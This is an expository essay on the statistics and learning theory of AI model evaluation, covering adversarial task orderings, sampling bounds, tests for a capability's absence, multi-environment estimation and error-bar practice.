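A stronger background assumption can make the claim decidable. The Stanford Encyclopedia gives the example of a naturalist who knows that either all but finitely many swans are white or all but finitely many are black. The naturalist picks one hypothesis and switches only when more than 70% of the swans observed so far have the other colour. The exceptions eventually run out, and the majority colour's share of the observed swans then keeps growing. An evaluator who could assume that a model either fails only finitely many tasks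 or passes only finitely many could settle which by the same method. The assumption would be false for a model that solves 800 tasks in every thousand, since it would pass and fail infinitely many, and both of the method's possible answers would be wrong.

An evaluator who already knows that the number of failures is finite can do better by reporting the number seen so far, which eventually equals the true number on every complete stream. But they may never know that they have reached it, because the opponent can delay the last failure for as long as they like.

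### "Has a long-run success rate of exactly zero"

A model can pass infinitely many tasks while its running rate, the share of tasks passed so far, approaches zero. If it passes only the tasks whose numbers are perfect squares (1, 4, 9, 16 and so on), it passes 100 of the first 10,000 tasks, or 1%, and 1,000 of the first million, or 0.1%.

Suppose the evaluator knows that the running rate approaches a limit and only has to decide whether it is zero or above zero. The opponent can still defeat every method by working in stages k = 1, 2, 3, ....

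1. In stage k, the opponent shows successes at a rate of 1/2ᵏ, placing each success at the end of a block of 2ᵏ tasks. They continue until the evaluator answers "above zero".
2. They then show only failures until the running rate is below 1/2ᵏ⁺¹.
3. They move on to stage k + 1 and repeat the procedure.

For example, the opponent begins by alternating failures and passes. Suppose the evaluator answers "above zero" after 10 tasks, 5 of them passes. The opponent adds 11 failures, which brings the running pass rate to 5/21, just under a quarter, and then makes every fourth task a pass. If the evaluator answers "above zero" again after 20 more tasks, the rate is 10/41. The opponent adds 40 failures, which brings it to 10/81, just under an eighth, and then makes every eighth task a pass.

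If the evaluator never answers "above zero" during some stage, that stage lasts forever. The long-run rate is then 1/2ᵏ, which is above zero, and the evaluator is wrong. If every stage ends, the running rate eventually stays below each of 1/4, 1/8, 1/16 and so on, so the long-run rate is zero. But the evaluator has answered "above zero" infinitely often and never settles on the correct answer. In both cases the stream has a long-run rate, as the rules require.

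The strategy requires the opponent to control when successes appear, which random draws would prevent, and to use ever smaller success rates. If the evaluator could assume the rate was either zero or at least 1%, they could answer "zero" whenever the running rate was below 0.5% and eventually be right on every stream. The same difficulty arises at any exact threshold. No method can decide in the limit whether a long-run rate is exactly 80%, but a method can distinguish a model at 80% from one at 79%.

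Kelly and Schulte show how to classify further claims by their logical form, using results that Gold and the philosopher Hilary Putnam published in 1965. A claim of the form "there is a test at which …" is verifiable if a finite record is enough to check the rest of the sentence. A claim of the form "at every test …" is refutable. A claim of the form "there is a point after which every test …", such as "fails only finitely often", is verifiable in the limit. If both a claim and its denial can be put in that form, the claim is decidable in the limit. The zero-rate claim has one more layer, because its form is "for every margin, there is a point after which the running rate always stays below that margin".

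### What a running average converges to

In the opponent's game about the zero rate, the evaluator's verdict never settles, but the running rate approaches zero whenever the true rate is zero. Estimating a rate is therefore easier than deciding whether it exactly equals a given value. The philosopher Hans Reichenbach recommended the running rate as a general estimate of long-run frequencies and called this "the straight rule". Schulte explains that Reichenbach justified the rule on the grounds that it converges to the long-run rate whenever there is one.

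This is true by definition, since a stream's long-run rate is the value that its running rate approaches. Some streams have no long-run rate. If one pass is followed by two failures, four passes, eight failures and so on, with each block twice as long as the last, the running rate swings forever between about one third and two thirds.

Even when a long-run success rate exists, it depends on the order of the tasks as well as on the model. Take the model that solves 800 tasks in each successive thousand of an infinite list. It solves infinitely many tasks and fails infinitely many, so an opponent can produce any long-run rate from 0% to 100% by reordering the list, with every task still appearing exactly once and the model unchanged. Alternating between the next solved task and the next failed one gives 50%, and showing one solved task for every 99 failed ones gives 1%. For any other rate strictly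 between 0% and 100%, the opponent shows a solved task whenever the running rate is below the target and a failed task otherwise. Placing solved tasks only at positions 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on gives 0%, and placing failed tasks only at those positions gives 100%.

Completeness is therefore not enough to make the running average informative, although it was enough to settle whether the model ever succeeds and whether it ever fails. The evaluator can still get an informative average if they know which task each result belongs to and have decided in advance how much each task counts.

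If the evaluator wants to estimate the model's long-run success rate in the order of the original list, they can ignore the order in which tasks arrive. They find the largest n such that the first n tasks on the list have all appeared, and report the share of those n that the model solved. On a complete stream, n grows without limit, so the estimate converges to 80% however the opponent shuffles the tasks. The opponent can still delay convergence by holding back task 1. The results so far never put any bounds on the long-run rate, because infinitely many tasks always remain.

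Unequal weights that add up to one give a stronger result. Let the first task have weight 1/2, the second 1/4, the third 1/8 and so on. Suppose the evaluator has seen the model pass tasks 1 and 4 and fail task 2. The passes contribute 1/2 + 1/16, or 56.25%, and the unseen tasks have a combined weight of 18.75%, so the true average lies between 56.25% and 75%. On a complete stream the unseen weight shrinks to zero, so the two bounds converge to the true average, and the evaluator knows at every step how large the error could be. These weights also make the zero-rate question easy, because a single pass puts the average above zero.

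### A finite family in the worst order

The same reasoning applies to the family of 1,000 equally weighted arithmetic tasks, of which the model solves 800. After all 1,000 tests, the evaluator knows which tasks the model solves, whatever the order. Before that, an opponent who chooses the order can make the score very misleading.

If the 200 failures come first, the score is 0% after 200 tasks. After 500 tasks, the model has passed 300 and failed 200, so the score is 60%. The evaluator can then be certain only that the model solves at least 300 of the 1,000 tasks and fails at least 200, so its true rate is between 30% and 80%. Here the true rate is 80%, because all 200 failures have already occurred.

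If the evaluator has seen s passes and f failures on different tasks from a family of N, the true pass rate is at least s/N and at most 1 − f/N. The table compares the two extreme orders.

| Tasks run | Score, failures first | Certain range | Score, passes first | Certain range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0% | 0–90% | 100% | 10–100% |
| 200 | 0% | 0–80% | 100% | 20–100% |
| 500 | 60% | 30–80% | 100% | 50–100% |
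| 900 | 77.8% | 70–80% | 88.9% | 80–90% |
| 1,000 | 80% | 80% | 80% | 80% |

An opponent who shows the passes first can keep the score at 100% for 800 tasks, but the 801st must be a failure. Likewise, after 200 failures the next task must be a pass. These limits exist because the family is finite and each task appears only once. If the opponent could repeat tasks, a thousand passes might all come from the same sum, so only distinct tasks count towards the range.

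The width of the range equals the share of the family that the evaluator has not tested, whatever the results. To narrow it to five percentage points, the evaluator would have to run 950 of the 1,000 tasks. If they have time for only 100, the range is 90 points wide, and they can narrow it only by assuming something about the untested tasks or about how the tested ones were chosen.

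## What random sampling guarantees

If an evaluator picks 100 of the 1,000 arithmetic tasks at random, with every task equally likely, the score on those 100 will usually fall within about 7 points of the true rate. This range is much narrower than one that is certain to hold, but there is a small probability that the score falls outside it.

The theory is simplest when the evaluator states a probability distribution over the task family and draws each test task from it independently, so the same task can come up twice. The model's average success rate under this distribution, μ, is the mean of p(t) with each task weighted by its probability. Each draw then produces a pass with probability μ, and by the strong law of large numbers the share of passes converges to μ almost surely.

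### How many tasks are enough

The law of large numbers doesn't specify how quickly the score approaches μ, but a bound that the statistician Wassily Hoeffding published in 1963 does. For n independent draws, each graded between 0 and 1, the probability that the score differs from μ by ε or more is at most 2e^(−2nε²).

For 95% confidence, the evaluator sets this expression equal to 0.05 and solves for n, which gives n = ln(40)/(2ε²). For an error of 2 percentage points, ε is 0.02 and n is 3.689/0.0008, or about 4,600 tasks.

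| Margin of error | Tasks for 95% confidence | Tasks for 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 185 | 265 |
| 5 points | 738 | 1,060 |
| 2 points | 4,612 | 6,623 |
| 1 point | 18,445 | 26,492 |

Halving the margin takes four times as many tasks, while going from 95% to 99% confidence takes only 44% more. The size of the family doesn't appear in the formula, so 4,612 draws are enough even for an infinite family. But the tasks in an infinite family can't all be equally likely to be drawn. An evaluator who wants to know what share of an infinite list the model solves could choose a cut-off, such as the first million tasks, and sample evenly below it. The guarantee would then cover only those million tasks.

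Hoeffding's bound is conservative because it holds for every possible μ. Evaluators more often use the central limit theorem, which implies that the average of many independent draws approximately follows a bell curve around μ. Its standard deviation, called the standard error, is √(μ(1 − μ)/n), and about 95% of scores fall within 1.96 standard errors of μ. For a model with a true rate of 80%, about 1,540 draws give a margin of error of 2 percentage points by this approximation.

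The family has only 1,000 tasks, so the evaluator has no reason to run the same task twice. Hoeffding's bound also holds for equal-probability draws without replacement, and the standard error shrinks because each test leaves fewer tasks unknown. For n draws from N tasks, the evaluator multiplies the expression under the square root by (N − n)/(N − 1). With 500 of the 1,000 tasks, the margin is 1.96 × √(0.8 × 0.2/500 × 500/999), or about 2.5 points. The table compares random draws with the ranges that are certain to hold whatever order the tasks are run in.

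| Tasks run | Width of the certain range | Width of the 95% range with random draws |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 90 points | 15 points |
| 200 | 80 points | 10 points |
| 500 | 50 points | 5 points |
| 900 | 10 points | 1.7 points |

The 95% means that if the evaluator repeated the whole exercise many times, about 95% of the resulting ranges would contain the true rate. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) note in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals With Fewer Than a Few Hundred Datapoints* that people commonly misread this as a 95% probability that the true rate lies in the one range they computed. Finding that probability requires a Bayesian calculation, which starts from a stated opinion about which rates are plausible.

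### The chance lies in the evaluator's draw

None of these calculations depends on which 200 tasks the model fails. The failures could be scattered at random, they could all be sums that require carrying a digit, or an opponent could have chosen them. In every case, a task drawn at random from the 1,000 has a 20% chance of being one the model fails. Random sampling requires no assumption about the structure of the model, a property that Wu and colleagues call crucial but often overlooked.

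The model doesn't have to behave randomly either. If it always gives the same answer to the same task, all the randomness comes from the evaluator's random draw of tasks. If its answers vary, the probability of a pass on a fresh draw is still μ, and the bound holds as long as one trial does not affect another.

The guarantee requires the opponent to choose a model before the draw, or at least without knowing its outcome. A developer who sees the list of selected tasks can train the model on exactly those tasks, and it may pass all of them while failing many others. An evaluator can also invalidate the guarantee by discarding draws that look unrepresentative, or by choosing later tasks based on earlier results without accounting for this in the analysis.

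Random sampling also doesn't make every quantity equally easy to estimate. If a model fails exactly one task in a pool of a million, 4,612 uniform draws will miss that task more than 99% of the time. The evaluator will estimate the average score very accurately but probably won't discover that the lowest score is zero.

### Deciding whether the rate is zero

With random draws, an evaluator can decide whether a long-run success rate is zero or above zero by answering "zero" until the first success and "above zero" from then on. An opponent who controls when successes appear can prevent every method from deciding this.

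If μ is zero, each draw succeeds with probability zero, so the evaluator almost surely keeps the correct answer. If μ is above zero, the probability of n failures in a row is (1 − μ)ⁿ, which approaches zero as n grows. A success therefore almost surely occurs, and the evaluator then switches permanently to the correct answer.

The opponent's strategy depended on successes that continue forever but become ever rarer. When all the draws come independently from one distribution, such streams have probability zero, because the share of successes almost surely approaches μ, and if μ is zero there are almost surely no successes. This result requires the distribution to stay the same. If the draws stay independent but the tasks keep getting harder, so that the nth draw succeeds with probability 1/n, then successes almost surely continue forever while their share approaches zero, and the evaluator's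 simple method ends up with the wrong answer.

The method can also take a very long time. If the model succeeds once in a million draws on average, the evaluator needs about three million draws for a 95% chance of seeing a success. No number of draws chosen in advance guarantees that chance for every success rate above zero.

### Verification with a small chance of error

Finitely many random trials strictly prove very little about a model's success rate. A model with a 1% success rate could pass a thousand trials in a row, however improbable that is, so a thousand passes do not prove that the rate is above 80%.

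Konstantin Genin and Kevin Kelly developed a version of verifiability that permits a small chance of error. In *Deduction, Induction, and Statistical Inference*, they defend this change with the example of a desktop calculator, which has a tiny physical chance of returning a wrong sum. If deduction required zero chance of error, no real calculator would ever perform a deduction. They propose counting an inference as deductive if its chance of error is guaranteed to be low.

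Genin and Kelly (2017), in *The Topology of Statistical Verifiability*, give two definitions. A claim is verifiable in chance if, for every error level α above zero, however small, some method meets two conditions:

1. If the claim is false, the probability that the method declares it true is at most α at each sample size.
2. If the claim is true, the probability that the method declares it true approaches 1 as the sample grows.

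Almost-sure verifiability is stricter. If the claim is false, the method's error probabilities, summed over all sample sizes, must not exceed α. If the claim is true, then with probability 1 the method must eventually return "true" and keep returning it as the sample grows.

The claim "the success rate is above 80%" meets both definitions. After n draws, the evaluator declares it true if the score is at least 80% plus a margin tₙ, where tₙ = √(ln(π²n²/6α)/(2n)). By Hoeffding's bound, the chance of a false declaration at sample size n is at most 6α/(π²n²). For α = 5%, this bound is about 3% at the first draw, 0.8% at the second and 0.3% at the third, and the bounds for all draws add up to 5%. The evaluator can therefore check the result after every draw and still have at most a 5% chance of ever making a false declaration.

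This freedom makes the margin wider than it would be for a single planned sample size. The margin is about 9 percentage points after 1,000 draws, 5 after 4,000 and 3 after 10,000. If the true rate is 85%, the evaluator can expect to need roughly 4,000 draws to declare that it is above 80%. If the true rate is 80.1%, the evaluator will need far more draws but will almost surely reach the same conclusion eventually.

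Genin and Kelly proved, under mild technical conditions, that the two definitions cover the same claims. Mathematicians call these claims open, meaning that a claim true of one probability distribution is also true of all distributions close enough to it. "Above 80%" is open, since if the rate is 81%, every rate within half a point of it is also above 80%. "Exactly 80%" is not open, because it is false at rates arbitrarily close to 80%. Any method that is likely to output "exactly 80%" after n draws is almost as likely to do so if the true rate is 80.0001%. The claim can only be refuted, like the claim that a model never fails.

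Genin and Kelly also proved a statistical version of Kelly's test for whether a question is solvable in the limit. It replaces strict refutability with statistical refutability, and convergence on every sequence with almost-sure convergence. Some questions that an opponent can make unsolvable are therefore solvable under random sampling. For example, an evaluator who answers "exactly 80%" whenever the score is within tₙ of 80%, and "not exactly 80%" otherwise, will almost surely settle on the correct answer.

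*Topological Criteria for Hypothesis Testing with Finite-Precision Measurements* (Boeken, Skapinakis and colleagues, 2026) extends this work and illustrates it with pairs of claims about the bias of a coin. The table applies these examples to a success rate, for an evaluator who knows that one claim in each pair is true.

| Claims to tell apart | What random draws make possible |
|---|---|
| Below 48%, or above 52% | a single sample size that keeps the chance of error low at every rate |
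| Below 50%, or above 50% | a low chance of a wrong verdict on either side, if the evaluator may withhold judgement |
| At most 50%, or above 50% | a low chance of wrongly declaring "above 50%", and convergence in both cases |
| A fraction, or √2 plus a fraction | convergence, but no uniform limit on the chance of error |
| A fraction, or not a fraction | no method that converges in every case |

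By Hoeffding's bound, 3,745 draws are enough to keep the chance of a wrong verdict below 5% in the first row. In the second row, no fixed number of draws is enough, because the true rate may be arbitrarily close to 50%. A fraction here is a ratio of two whole numbers, possibly negative, so √2 − 1, or about 41.4%, is a possible rate of the second kind in the fourth row. The last row shows that random sampling doesn't make every question solvable, although nobody evaluating an AI model needs to know whether its success rate is a fraction.

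### Claims that a capability is absent

Another claim that random draws can refute but not verify is that a model's success rate is exactly zero. If the model succeeds once in a billion attempts, a thousand trials will almost certainly contain no successes, just as they would if the rate were zero. To support a claim that the model lacks an ability, the evaluator therefore has to choose a threshold and test whether the success rate is below it.

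Zero successes in 299 independent trials support a success rate below 1% at 95% confidence, because if the true rate were 1% or higher, the probability of seeing no successes would be at most 0.99²⁹⁹, or 4.95%. With 298 trials, that limit is just over 5%, so 299 is the minimum. Supporting a rate below 0.1% requires 2,995 trials without a success. Twelve trials without a success only support a rate below about 22%.

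*When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?* (Bukkapatnam and Karuturi, 2026) develops this reasoning by treating absence as a one-sided hypothesis test with a safety threshold p₀. It derives exact tests for any number of successes k in n independent trials. Supporting a success rate below 1% takes 299 trials if none succeed and 473 if one does.

Bukkapatnam and Karuturi also calculate the power of such tests, which is the probability that an evaluation will establish absence when the true rate is below the threshold. An evaluation with 100 trials cannot establish absence at a threshold of 1%, because even a model exactly at the threshold would have a 37% chance of never succeeding. With 299 trials and no successes allowed, the power is 74% if the true rate is 0.1%, but only 22% if it is 0.5%. When they applied their methods to published evaluations, they found that several widely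 cited negative results are underpowered at the thresholds implied by the accompanying policy claims. The models may well lack the capabilities, but the evaluations were too small to establish that.

A sequential test can reduce the number of trials needed. After each trial, the evaluator divides the probability of the results so far at a low success rate, such as 0.1%, by their probability at the threshold rate, here 1%. Each failure multiplies this ratio by 0.999/0.99, or about 1.009, and each success divides it by ten. Testing stops when the ratio is large enough to conclude that the capability is absent, or small enough to give up on that conclusion. If the model really lacks the capability, this method can cut the average number of trials by as much as 40% without weakening the guarantees, according to Bukkapatnam and Karuturi.

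Testing many capabilities raises the number of trials needed again. If an evaluator runs independent tests of 20 capabilities, all exactly at the threshold, and allows a 5% chance of error for each, the chance of wrongly clearing at least one is about 64%. The Bonferroni correction, one of two that Bukkapatnam and Karuturi adapt to this problem, divides the 5% among the 20 tests. With a threshold of 1%, the evaluator then needs 597 trials without a success to clear each capability.

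These numbers hold only if the trials are independent draws from the distribution the claim is about. If an evaluator repeats one prompt 299 times, the result applies only to that prompt. Even a low rate may be too high for some purposes. An attacker who can make 1,000 independent attempts at a success rate of 0.5% has more than a 99% chance of succeeding at least once.

### Several environments at once

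A random sample supports conclusions only about the distribution it came from. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) gives the example of a system that answers 60% of the cybersecurity questions in a standard set. One can predict a similar score on other questions from that set, but not on real-world tasks, which don't come from it.

If the evaluator can describe several possible uses of a model, each as a probability distribution over tasks, they can try to estimate the model's success rate in each one. Wu and colleagues call these distributions environments. They ask how many trials the evaluator needs in order to estimate the success rates in m environments so that, with probability at least 1 − δ, every estimate is within ε of the true rate.

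In the worst case, the evaluator needs at least on the order of m/ε² trials. To prove this, Wu and colleagues give each environment a single task of its own, which the model fails with probability either ½ + 2ε or ½ − 2ε. Finding out which takes on the order of 1/ε² trials, as does detecting a slight bias in a coin. Results on one task give no information about the others, so the evaluator must repeat this for all m environments. Looking only for the environment with the worst success rate requires no fewer trials, because any of the m could be the worst.

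Environments can take far fewer trials to test when they share tasks. Suppose a model serves 50 groups of users, and each group draws its requests evenly from its own half of a family of a million tasks, with the halves overlapping in various ways. Sampling separately for each group takes about 475,000 trials in total, by Hoeffding's bound, to get all 50 estimates within 2 points of the true values with 95% confidence.

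The evaluator can instead draw tasks uniformly at random from the whole million and use each result for every group whose half includes that task. To estimate one group's success rate, the evaluator counts each pass on a task in that group's half as 2 and everything else as 0, then averages over all draws. Passes count as 2 because the group asks for these tasks twice as often as the evaluator draws them. About 38,000 trials are enough for all 50 groups.

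This is an example of importance weighting. In general, the evaluator chooses a proposal distribution q, draws tasks from it, and for environment pᵢ multiplies the result on task t by pᵢ(t)/q(t). The weighted average has the correct expected value as long as q gives some probability to every task that occurs in any environment. But the average can vary a lot if tasks that are common in an environment are rarely drawn from q, because a few results then get very large weights.

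The chi-squared divergence measures this mismatch. For a list of tasks, χ²(p‖q) is the sum of p(t)²/q(t) over all tasks t, minus 1. It is zero if the two distributions are the same. For any q, some environment has the largest divergence from q, and the chi-squared radius V is the smallest the evaluator can make this largest divergence by choosing q. In the example with 50 groups, V is at most 1. For m environments with no tasks in common, V is m − 1.

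Wu and colleagues proved that the evaluator can estimate all m rates using on the order of (1 + V) log(m/δ)/ε² trials. To limit the effect of rare, heavily weighted results, their protocol divides the draws into blocks, calculates each block's weighted average, and reports the median of these averages. If V stays small, doubling the number of environments adds very few trials.

They also proved that this protocol is close to the best possible, under one condition. Any protocol that draws from a fixed q needs at least on the order of V/ε² trials, provided that no environment puts far more probability than q on extremely rare tasks. They extended this result to adaptive protocols under a similar condition, but whether the bound holds without any condition is an open problem. The logarithm of m is also unavoidable, even when V is at most 1.

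The method can cover infinitely many environments if each one is close to a member of some finite set of them. In one example, each task is a string of k binary digits, every digit is 1 with the same probability θ, and each θ between 0 and 1 defines an environment. The required number of trials grows only with the square root of k, apart from a logarithmic factor. But evaluators must know the task probabilities in each environment to calculate the weights, and they can usually only estimate these probabilities for real users.

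### Error bars in current guidance

Much of the current advice on error bars follows *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024). Miller assumes that a benchmark's questions were drawn at random from a much larger, unseen population of questions, and recommends reporting the standard error and the number of questions with every score. The formulas depend on this assumption, so if nobody drew the questions at random, the error bars describe the uncertainty that a random draw would have produced.

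Reading tests often ask several questions about one passage, and a model that misunderstands the passage may get them all wrong. Miller therefore treats the passages as the independent draws and calculates clustered standard errors. On DROP, a reading benchmark with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, the clustered standard error was 1.34 points, three times the 0.44 points from the simple formula.

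Miller also recommends asking the model each question several times when its answers vary. If the model's chance of answering correctly is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across the questions, asking each one twice reduces the variance of the score by a third, and asking four times halves it. Further repetition can't reduce it by more than two thirds, because the remaining variance comes from the choice of questions. When adding a new question takes no more effort than repeating an old one, it is better to add new questions.

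When two models answer the same questions, evaluators can compare them more precisely by using the difference between their scores on each question. In Miller's invented example, two models score 65.5% and 63.0% on 5,000 mathematics problems. Treating the scores as independent gives the difference a standard error of about 1 point. Pairing the answers reduces it to 0.7 points, because the two models tend to get the same problems wrong.

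Bowyer and colleagues object to Miller's use of the central limit theorem for small benchmarks. If a model gets all 20 questions wrong, the usual formula gives a standard error of zero, which implies certainty that the model can never succeed. In their simulations with 100 questions, 95% intervals contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time. They recommend Bayesian intervals or the Wilson interval, which runs from 0% to about 16% for 20 failures out of 20. The Clopper-Pearson interval, which is based on exact probabilities, always contains the true rate at least as often as stated, but they consider it wider than necessary in practice.

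In January 2026, NIST published draft recommended practices for automated benchmark tests. Executive Gov, a trade publication, reports that the draft asks evaluators to give confidence intervals or standard errors and to avoid generalising beyond a benchmark's intended scope. According to NIST's later work on statistical models, the usual standard error suits claims about a wider population of questions but overstates the uncertainty about performance on the fixed benchmark. NAAIMES advises evaluators to use power analysis when judging whether a benchmark has enough questions, and to weigh the number of questions and trials against the cost.

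Evaluators still often publish scores without error bars, according to *evalci* (2026), which presents a software library for calculating them. In its re-analysis of one public leaderboard, a third of the gaps between neighbouring models were not statistically significant after correction for the number of comparisons.

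## Whether convergence with probability one is enough

An evaluator who samples randomly converges with probability one, but an unlucky sequence of draws could still mislead them forever. Kelly argued in chapter 13 of *The Logic of Reliable Inquiry* that this exception matters, and that a reliable method should find the truth on every sequence the background assumptions allow. In a review of the book, the philosopher of science Patrick Suppes (1998) disagreed and defended convergence with probability one as good enough for science.

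### Kelly's objections

Kelly objects to treating "probability zero" as "impossible", because the sequence that actually occurs may belong to a set with probability zero.

He also objects that a set is negligible only relative to a probability measure, which assigns probabilities to sets of sequences. For example, anyone who calls an endless run of heads negligible assumes something about the coin.

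Kelly points out that convergence theorems rely on countable additivity. This rule says that for an infinite list of mutually exclusive events, the probability that one of them occurs equals the sum of their separate probabilities. Finite additivity requires this only for finite lists.

Suppose an evaluator thinks there is a 50% chance that a model never fails. The other 50% is divided among infinitely many possibilities, in which the first failure comes at test 1, test 2 and so on. Countable additivity requires their probabilities to add up to 50%, for example 25%, 12.5%, 6.25% and so on. The probability that the first failure comes after test n therefore shrinks towards zero as n grows. With these numbers, the evaluator is 99.9% confident after ten passes in a row that the model never fails.

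Under finite additivity alone, the evaluator can assign zero probability to each particular test being the first failure and still assign 50% to the model failing somewhere. The evaluator's confidence that the model never fails then stays at 50% after any finite number of passes. The evaluator in the first case grew confident partly from the data and partly from assuming countable additivity.

Countable additivity can even make an undecidable claim decidable. No method can decide, for every possible stream of passes and failures, whether a model fails only finitely often. But suppose the evaluator assigns countably additive probabilities to these streams. Then for each stage d = 1, 2, 3, …, the evaluator can choose two test numbers, k and a larger number l, as follows.

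1. The evaluator makes k so large that there is a probability of less than 1/2ᵈ⁺¹ that the failures come to an end, but only after test k.
2. The evaluator makes l so large that there is a probability of less than 1/2ᵈ⁺¹ that the failures go on forever, but none occurs between tests k and l.

At stage d, the evaluator answers "infinitely many failures" if the model fails between tests k and l, and "finitely many" if it doesn't. This answer is wrong with probability less than 1/2ᵈ. The error probabilities over all stages therefore have a finite sum, so by the Borel-Cantelli lemma the evaluator almost surely makes only finitely many mistakes and settles on the correct answer.

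In *Absolute versus probabilistic classification in a logical setting*, Jain, Martin and Stephan (2006) use an argument of this kind to prove that, for any claim in their formal language, some method settles the claim in the limit across a set of possible worlds with probability one. The result assumes that the data include both positive and negative facts.

An opponent can still defeat the evaluator's method by adding another failure each time the evaluator answers "finitely many". The resulting stream has probability zero only because the evaluator's own measure assigns it that probability. In this example, "with probability one" expresses an opinion about which models are likely, and that opinion may be wrong.

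### Suppes's reply

Suppes answers that most statisticians regard a result with probability one as being as close to certainty as anyone can expect in the real world. He has some sympathy for Bayesians who doubt that countable additivity is always desirable. But Kelly offers no really interesting scientific example in which the exceptions matter, and Suppes doubts that any exist. He says physicists would mostly take such worries as a sign of bad methodology or as something to joke about.

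This reply is convincing when scientists have good evidence for the probabilities they use, as they do for radioactive decay, but less convincing when the probabilities only express someone's opinion, as in the example above.

### Learning from randomly drawn text

The weaker standard helps a lot because it lets a learner treat the absence of evidence as evidence. In the earlier example, a model solves either every sum or exactly those in which both numbers have at most n digits, for some unknown n. A developer who publishes only the model's successes, in an order they choose, can prevent any evaluator from reliably settling on which is true.

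Suppose instead that the developer draws the sums at random. The longer number in a sum has one digit with probability 1/2, two digits with probability 1/4, three with probability 1/8 and so on. The developer publishes every success and no failures, and the evaluator knows how the developer draws the sums.

After N published successes, the evaluator counts the digits, m, in the longest number so far. The evaluator guesses "every sum" if m is at least ½ log₂ N, and "up to m digits" otherwise. The threshold is 3 digits after 64 successes and 6 after 4,096.

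If the model solves every sum, the chance that m is below the threshold is at most e^(−√N), or about one in 22,000 after 100 successes. Added up over all N, these chances have a finite total, so the evaluator almost surely ends up with the right answer. If the model's limit is six digits, the threshold rises above six after 4,096 successes. A six-digit number has almost certainly appeared by then, and the evaluator settles on six.

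Jain and colleagues give a more general example. Each whole number x in the target set, starting from 0, appears with probability 1/2ˣ⁺¹, and the remaining draws are blank. Any class of sets that a learner can identify from an informant then becomes learnable from text with probability one. For instance, if 9 belongs to the target, it appears in about one draw in a thousand, and the chance of not seeing it in 10,000 draws is less than one in 17,000. A learner that hasn't seen 9 by then can reasonably treat it as a negative example.

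The idea goes back to James Horning's 1969 work, published two years after Gold's paper. *Unsupervised Language Acquisition* (Clark, 2001) presents a proof that covers practically every class of languages that linguists study. The proof assumes that each language comes with a known, computable distribution over its strings. The learner waits until it has enough data to tell which of the first n strings belong to the target, with a chance of error below 1/2ⁿ for each of the first n languages. It then guesses the first language that agrees with the data about those strings.

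Clark also shows that the draws need not be independent. They can come from a stationary ergodic process, in which the probabilities don't change over time and each string's share of the data almost surely approaches its probability. A process that draws one string at random and then repeats it forever is not ergodic, and a learner who sees only that string can't identify the language.

### When nobody knows the distribution

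The evaluator's rule for sums depends on knowing how the developer draws them. Suppose the developer makes each additional digit one-eighth as likely, instead of half as likely. Every sum can still appear, but the longest number among N successes now typically has only about ⅓ log₂ N digits, which is below the evaluator's threshold. If the model solves every sum, the chance that the evaluator's current answer is right is below 1% after about a million successes, and the evaluator almost surely ends up giving wrong answers forever. Under the original way of drawing sums, the streams that cause this failure have probability zero.

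Angluin proved in 1988 that no rule can handle every distribution, though a cleverer one might handle both of these. Her result, as stated in *On the Limits of Language Generation* (Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas, 2024), applies to any class of languages that doesn't meet her telltale condition, which means that no learner can identify the class from every text. For every learner, there is a language in the class, and a distribution over all its strings, for which the learner fails with probability at least 1/3. *A Characterization of List Language Identification in the Limit* (Charikar, Pabbaraju and Tewari, 2025) follows Angluin's approach and raises this bound to 1/2.

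The proof turns a text arranged by an opponent into a distribution.

1. Take any fixed text x₁, x₂, x₃, … and give these items the probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, adding the probabilities together when an item repeats. Every string in the language then has some chance of appearing.
2. A learner who receives the fixed text can simulate random draws from this distribution by tossing a coin until it lands heads. If the first head comes on toss i, the learner uses xᵢ as the next draw.
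3. Suppose some method succeeds with probability above 1/2 on random draws from every distribution. By using this method on the simulated draws, the learner succeeds with probability above 1/2 on every fixed text.
4. The learner can then do without the coin. At each step, it works out what it would guess after every possible series of tosses, and gives the most common guess. Eventually more than half of the possible series lead to the correct language, so the most common guess is correct from then on.

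The result is a deterministic learner that succeeds on every text. If the class doesn't meet Angluin's condition, no such learner exists, so the method in step 3 can't exist either.

Partial knowledge of the distribution can be enough. *Language Learning from Stochastic Input* (Kapur and Bilardi, 1992) describes a learner that only has to compute a lower bound on the probability of each string in each language. With such a bound, an evaluator can work out how long to wait for a sum before concluding that the model can't solve it. *Identification of Probabilities* (2017) presents an algorithm for independent draws from an unknown distribution that some computer program can generate. It searches through the possible programs and almost surely settles on one that gives the right distribution. This is consistent with Angluin's theorem because all programs fit on a single list, while the distributions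 available to an opponent do not.

Methods that converge on every sequence also work on random draws from an unknown distribution. Kalavasis and colleagues prove that independent draws almost surely produce every string of the target eventually, so they form a complete text. They also convert any learner that succeeds on every text into one whose chance of error falls almost exponentially as the data grow. The new learner divides the data into batches, runs the old learner on each batch and adopts the guess shared by a large majority of them. With labelled examples, which resemble graded test results, they achieve a fully exponential rate for every class whose languages can be listed. But the rate depends on the unknown distribution, so the evaluator still can't calculate in advance how many tests are enough.

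Any class that is learnable from random draws, whatever their distribution, is therefore also learnable from an opponent's text. Mehrotra, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Differentially Private Language Generation and Identification in the Limit*, found that this changes under differential privacy, which limits how much any one data item may affect the learner's output. Suppose a learner must distinguish the even numbers from the set of all whole numbers. A single odd number would normally rule out the even numbers, but a private learner can't rely on a single item. Random draws keep producing odd numbers at a steady rate, so the evidence accumulates, but an opponent can space them further and further apart, and no private learner succeeds on every text.

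### Belot's topological measure of size

In *Absolutely No Free Lunches!* (2020), the philosopher Gordon Belot compares sets of sequences using a topological notion of smallness instead of probabilities. This notion can be explained with a game in which two players take turns adding a finite block of heads and tails to a sequence. The second player tries to keep the finished sequence out of a given set. The set is meagre, or topologically small, exactly when the second player has a strategy that always works.

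Belot considers methods that predict the next item in an endless sequence of zeros and ones. If a method must eventually get every prediction right, it can succeed on only countably many sequences. Once it stops making mistakes, its predictions determine the rest of the sequence, so each sequence it succeeds on is determined by a finite opening, and there are only countably many finite openings. A more lenient standard allows mistakes to continue as long as their share approaches zero. A method can then succeed on uncountably many sequences, but they still form a meagre set. The second player can keep the sequence out of this set by adding long blocks in which every prediction is wrong.

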